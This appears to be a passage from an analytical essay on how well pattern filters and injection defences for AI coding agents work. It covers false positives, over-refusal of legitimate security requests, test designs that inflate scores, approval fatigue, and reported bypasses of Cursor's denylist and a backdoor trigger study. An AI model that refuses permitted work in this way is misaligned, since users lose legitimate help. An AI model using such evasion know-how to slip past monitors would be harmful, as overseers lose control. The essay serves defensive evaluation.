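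Most of the errors found by hand involved commands that looked more dangerous than they were. In five of the eight wrong detections, a command downloaded data and passed it to a program such as Python, which looks like running downloaded code, but the program was only formatting the data for a person to read.

Another false alarm came from confusing a file's contents with a command. An agent had used a here-document to write a new file, and the resolver classed the action as destructive because of words in the text being saved. A harmless version would be:

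    cat > lesson.txt <<END
    Type echo and a message, then press Enter.
    END

The shell saves the sentence and never runs `echo`, but rule A would block the command. Taneja and Weber found the same kind of error in comments and haven't fixed it.

Their measurements also mistakenly included code that wasn't written for a shell. The script that collected code from the skills was supposed to pass only shell code to the resolver. If it didn't recognise a block's label as a shell, it checked whether the block began with the name of a command, but it left the label attached, so the label counted as the first word. Ten common labels, including `python`, `go` and `git`, are also command names. Blocks with those labels therefore passed the check whatever they contained, and the resolver read Python or Go code as shell code.

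Correcting this error removed 110,319 blocks from the shell code count. An earlier version of the study had counted 20 skills that changed account permissions and three that deployed software, and both counts fell to zero. The error was in the research script, so it didn't block anyone's work, but a product that sorts code blocks the same way would make the same mistake on live output.

### Who bears the loss

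False positives don't affect all of a system's users equally. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes 10,000 replies a month, including 100 to the person who teaches the staff to use computers. If the filter wrongly blocks 30 replies, its false positive rate is 0.3%. But if all 30 were lessons about commands and files for the teacher, that person loses 30% of their replies and nobody else loses any. This difference doesn't show up in the overall rate or in a survey of satisfied users.

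Programmers are in much the same position, because the documents they work with are full of instructions. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a set of defences against prompt injection wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved material, mostly text such as documentation of system commands. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), models trained to resist injected instructions refused a harmless note on how to "ignore whitespace differences" between two versions of a file, because attackers often use the word "ignore". One of these defences refused 3.3% to 6.7% of harmless texts with such words in general contexts and 45% to 65% of those about security. Both sets of defences target instructions hidden in what a model reads, so the figures don't transfer to filters that search output for commands. But the words that trigger these defences are also common in a programming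 assistant's answers.

Legitimate security work is the hardest to distinguish from misuse because it involves the strings that filters look for. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. These refusals came from the models themselves rather than a separate filter. The models showed the same bias even when requests stated that the user was authorised to do the work.

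## Whether a filter makes its owners feel safer than they are

Critics often say pattern filters give a "false sense of security". The phrase combines the claim that test results overstate how much a filter protects with the claim that people take more risks because they have one. Each claim needs its own evidence. An inflated test score does little harm if nobody takes more risks because of it, and people can take too many risks even when the score is accurate.

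### Tests made from the filter's own patterns

A rule's test score depends on the choice of test commands as much as on the rule. Suppose the developer of rule A tests it on 100 commands that print a message, all written with `echo`. The rule catches all 100, and it would catch another thousand written the same way. If half of the 100 had used `printf`, it would have caught 50.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied language-model add-ons with a hidden trigger that makes the model write a malicious shell command. They tested two output filters on six versions of one such command. A filter that searched for known malicious strings caught four versions every time but never caught the other two. A filter that looked for the structure of dangerous commands caught all six and flagged no harmless replies. But its rules included steps for undoing the kinds of disguise used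 in the test, so the perfect score shows that the filter works as designed but is weak evidence that it would catch other versions.

Other researchers have measured what happens when the wording changes, although they tested filters on a model's input. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested a firewall for a simulated robot that acts on text it reads from objects around it. Anyone who can attach a label to an object can therefore try to give the robot orders. The firewall first checks the text against keyword rules, then sends some suspicious cases to a language model. Attacks succeeded 83.5% of the time on average without the firewall, but those that used the patterns in its rules never succeeded when it was on.

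Dorzhiev then tried 19 reworded attacks 30 times each, and the robot obeyed in 58 of the 570 trials, or 10.2%. All 58 came from two of the attacks, which succeeded 30 and 28 times. Three more passed the firewall, but the robot's own model didn't follow them, so the firewall missed five of the 19 attacks. The keyword rules had marked every successful attack as clean, so the language model behind them never examined it. Dorzhiev claims the 0% figure only for known patterns.

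The clearest comparison comes from Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*. They attacked a model that reads a text, such as a support ticket, and chooses one of several listed options. They sorted their attacks into families and wrote a sanitiser using only some of them. Before testing it on the rest, they recorded a digital fingerprint of its code so they could show that they hadn't adjusted it afterwards.

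| Attacks | Success without the sanitiser | Success with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the families used to write it | 22.9% | 6.5% | 72% |
| Sentences from families kept out of its design | 36.8% | 27.0% | 27% |

Khan and P also wrote a broader sanitiser with the whole list of families in mind. It cut the success rate of the second row's attacks to 15.5%, so part of the frozen sanitiser's weakness came from what they had deliberately ignored when writing it. A developer who reads the test cases before testing a filter has the same advantage, often unintentionally.

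The average also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose among attack strings. Across 34 strings, the average success rate against the frozen sanitiser was about 18%. When Khan and P picked the best string for each text, success rose to 84%, compared with 87% with no sanitiser. The 84% figure applies to an attacker who can find out which string works. The texts were synthetic, and Khan and P wrote the attacks themselves, so the percentages don't transfer to filters on shell commands. But the comparison shows how a defence can look useful on average and give almost no protection against someone who can keep trying.

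### Scores that depend on the test's design

The way researchers count can change the result even when the test cases are fixed, as with the two averages for Taneja and Weber's resolver. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a larger effect when they audited their own defence, which can allow a request, deny it or refer it to a person. Its false positive rate was 11.7% if referrals counted as positives and 1.5% if only denials did.

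The test material also contained clues that real requests wouldn't have. About two-thirds of the 5,000 records consisted of a text inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone showed whether the record was labeled harmful or harmless. For the same texts, adding a wrapper raised detection from 86% to 98% and lowered false positives from 21.2% to 3.2%.

A short trial would also have been misleading because the system used different thresholds during warm-up. The rule that denied requests with high risk scores denied 24 of the first 48 requests and none of the remaining 4,952. When some of the early texts came up again, the system sent them to a person instead. A developer who tried a few dozen requests would have seen the system block attacks by itself, but after deployment it would mostly have referred decisions to a person.

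### What zero errors can show

A test with no errors looks conclusive, but it leaves room for an error rate that depends on the number of cases. The earlier calculation for an agent's run of approved actions works for filters too. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 for the error rate p gives the highest rate that N clean cases leave open at 95% confidence:

    p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

At any higher rate, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. 3 ÷ N is a good approximation for all but the smallest tests. The table applies the formula to four tests in which a filter blocked nothing legitimate.

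| Test | Legitimate cases | Highest false positive rate still open |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on replies in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* | 3 | 63.2% |
| Dorzhiev's robot firewall | 20 | 13.9% |
| Default settings in *Parallax* | 50 | 5.8% |
| The 22 regexes in Liu and colleagues' main test | 329 | 0.9% |

The formula requires independent cases, so repetitions of one case don't count. Fu and Gao's test covered 864 malicious outputs, but these were six versions of a command, each inserted 144 times, and a fixed rule that catches a version once will generally catch it again. With N = 6, the upper limit on the miss rate is 39.3%, compared with 0.3% if all 864 cases had been independent.

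The test cases must also resemble real use, which can't be checked with a formula. Dorzhiev's 20 harmless commands each named a single zone for the robot to visit. The firewall blocks any message that names both zone A and zone B, so it would presumably refuse an order to carry a box from one to the other. Testing more single-zone commands wouldn't have revealed this. Measured results show the same problem with the 22 regexes. They blocked none of 329 safe commands, which suggests a false-alarm rate of at most 0.9%, but they blocked 1.6% of another of Liu and colleagues' sets.

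The bound is least useful for attacks. It relies on the test cases being a random sample of the outputs the filter will process, but an attacker who finds one version that gets through will use it every time. Fu and Gao's string filter caught two-thirds of the outputs in the test, but it would catch none from an attacker who kept using either of the two versions it missed.

### What a log of blocked items leaves out

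Owners of a filter usually have a log of what it blocked. The log includes false alarms but not the harmful outputs the filter missed, so a long log can look like proof that the filter works when it isn't. In the sandbox experiment, the 22 regexes blocked 49 of 600 commands, while another 436 ran successfully. A log of the blocked commands would have had the same 49 entries without those 436.

A keyword guard in the defence that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited denied 27 requests, but 23 of them were harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. An owner who read "27 requests denied" as 27 attacks stopped would have been wrong about most of them and would have had no sign that the system allowed 182 malicious requests in the same run.

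Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret. If a filter blocks 40 commands one month and 10 the next, there may have been fewer attacks, or the attackers may have found wording that the filter misses.

To estimate M, someone has to review a random sample of the outputs the filter let through, which takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If a reviewer reads 300 outputs and finds nothing harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share is still 1%. A system that has passed 100,000 outputs could therefore have let through about 1,000 harmful ones.

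### Why people approve almost everything

Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's post on how it built auto mode. The post calls the inattention that sets in after many prompts "approval fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests were harmless and users rejected exactly the other 3%, they would be perfect reviewers, and Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine. Its experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence, because testers rejected only 13.6% of them. The results are also consistent with fatigue. According to the website Hyrax, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

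Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that people read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. This is plausible, though someone may reject a plan over a preference unrelated to safety.

Chen and Lin argue that approval fatigue makes the denylist the main protection. If users approve nearly every request, commands that no rule covers run almost as freely as those on the allowlist. Only the deny rules still work when nobody is paying attention, but Chen and Lin found that most real denylists have gaps. Their argument is weaker in auto mode, where a model judge reviews many of the commands that would otherwise go to the user.

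### Whether the filter causes the risk-taking

Approval fatigue shows that people are poor reviewers, but not that a filter is the cause. They may be tired of prompts and have no opinion about the filter.

Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey, claims that confidence in filters leads people to switch off human checks. The security company found an exploitable gap in ten of the eleven open-source agents it tested, but it didn't measure users' confidence, so the claim about people is an inference. Convenience is a simpler explanation for at least some of the behaviour. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that frequent approval requests prevent a user from starting a long task and walking away, and that some developers turn the checks off. They could do this even if they believed their filter was useless.

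Research on automation makes the claim more plausible. In a 1993 experiment, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several tasks on a flight simulator while an automatic system checked for faults. People noticed fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring for faults was their only task, people noticed the failures very well. A developer who does other work while an agent runs is in a similar position to the people doing several tasks. But the experiment didn't test command filters, so applying its results to them is another inference.

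A direct test would randomly assign users to work with or without a filter, show both groups the same number of approval prompts, and count how many planted commands each group approved. A second version could tell all users that a filter was present but switch it off for half of them, which would separate the effect of believing in a filter from the effect of having one. None of the coding-agent studies described here made either comparison.

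Even if a filter does lead its owner to stop reviewing commands, the result isn't always more harm. Let f be the share of harmful commands that the filter catches and u the share that the reviewer used to catch:

    harmful commands that run, reviewer only:   1 − u
    harmful commands that run, filter only:     1 − f

Replacing the reviewer with the filter increases the harm only if the filter catches a smaller share of harmful commands than the reviewer did (f < u). The 22 regexes caught 17% of dangerous commands in Liu and colleagues' main test, and the tired testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6%. On those figures, which come from different sets of commands, replacing the testers with the regexes would make little difference. If the reviewer had caught half, the switch would raise the share of harmful commands that run from 50% to 83%. False confidence in the filter therefore does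 the most harm when it leads careful reviewers to stop checking.

People may also give an agent more work because they trust its safeguards. In Anthropic's data from real use, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. At those rates, the total number of sessions with serious harm would rise only if people ran more than 2.6 times as many sessions in auto mode. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes. That is a much smaller increase, though it doesn't count sessions. This is some evidence that a safeguard can reduce harm even if people rely on it more. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because users could choose their mode, and auto mode's main safeguard is a model judge, which catches far more than a short list of patterns does.

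### A retired denylist and a series of patches

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, once let users list commands that the agent must not run without permission. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Backslash reported at least four ways around the list. According to Information Security Buzz, Cursor first replied that users could have prevented the problem by configuring the list more carefully. Cursor later confirmed it would retire the feature in version 1.3.

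The researchers accused Cursor of giving users "a false sense of security" by encouraging them to rely on the list and then blaming them when it failed. Cursor's decision to drop the feature is good evidence that the list was hard to defend. But the researchers tested the product and didn't survey its users, so it is unknown how many people trusted the list or took risks because of it. Cursor's first reply was also weak, because users can configure a list carefully only if they know which commands are missing, and those who don't know are the most likely to rely on a ready-made control.

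Repeated repairs can create the same impression of safety. Elad Meged, the researcher who kept recovering secrets from Anthropic's public project, told Help Net Security in July 2026 that each patch changed what the system treated as safe, which showed where to look next. Each patch fixed the flaw it was meant to fix, so Meged doesn't call them careless. Meged criticizes paying a separate reward for each flaw, saying this sends the message "we consider this closed" while the underlying weakness remains.

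Patch counts are ambiguous in much the same way as counts of blocked commands. Ten repairs could mean that few flaws remain or that the design keeps producing them. Meged, who has direct experience of the code, favours the second explanation, but the account is one researcher's reading of a series of repairs and doesn't measure what the software's owners believed.

### Whether warnings solve the problem

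Defenders of pattern filters can reply that a filter misleads nobody if its maker describes it honestly. Several makers do. Anthropic warns about deny rules, and NVIDIA advises using other controls as well. Anthropic also put "dangerously" in the name of the option that skips all permission prompts, and describes using that option as "unsafe in most situations" in its post on auto mode.

These warnings show that not all makers of these tools overpromise, which weakens the charge that filters are inherently deceptive. But users may not read the warnings or act on them, and some developers use the option with "dangerously" in its name anyway. Those developers may understand the risk and accept it for the sake of speed, in which case nobody has misled them, but their computers are no safer.

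To label a filter honestly, its maker must also know what the software does. Microsoft described a check that its code executor didn't contain, and NVIDIA published an example with the filter left off. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had documented that their output guard never acted on any test record, and then found the 27 denials. In the first two cases, an owner who trusted the documentation would have felt protected by a filter that wasn't running. An owner can easily find such a mistake by sending a harmless string that a rule should match, such as the word "ethernet" in NVIDIA's tutorial, and checking whether it gets through.
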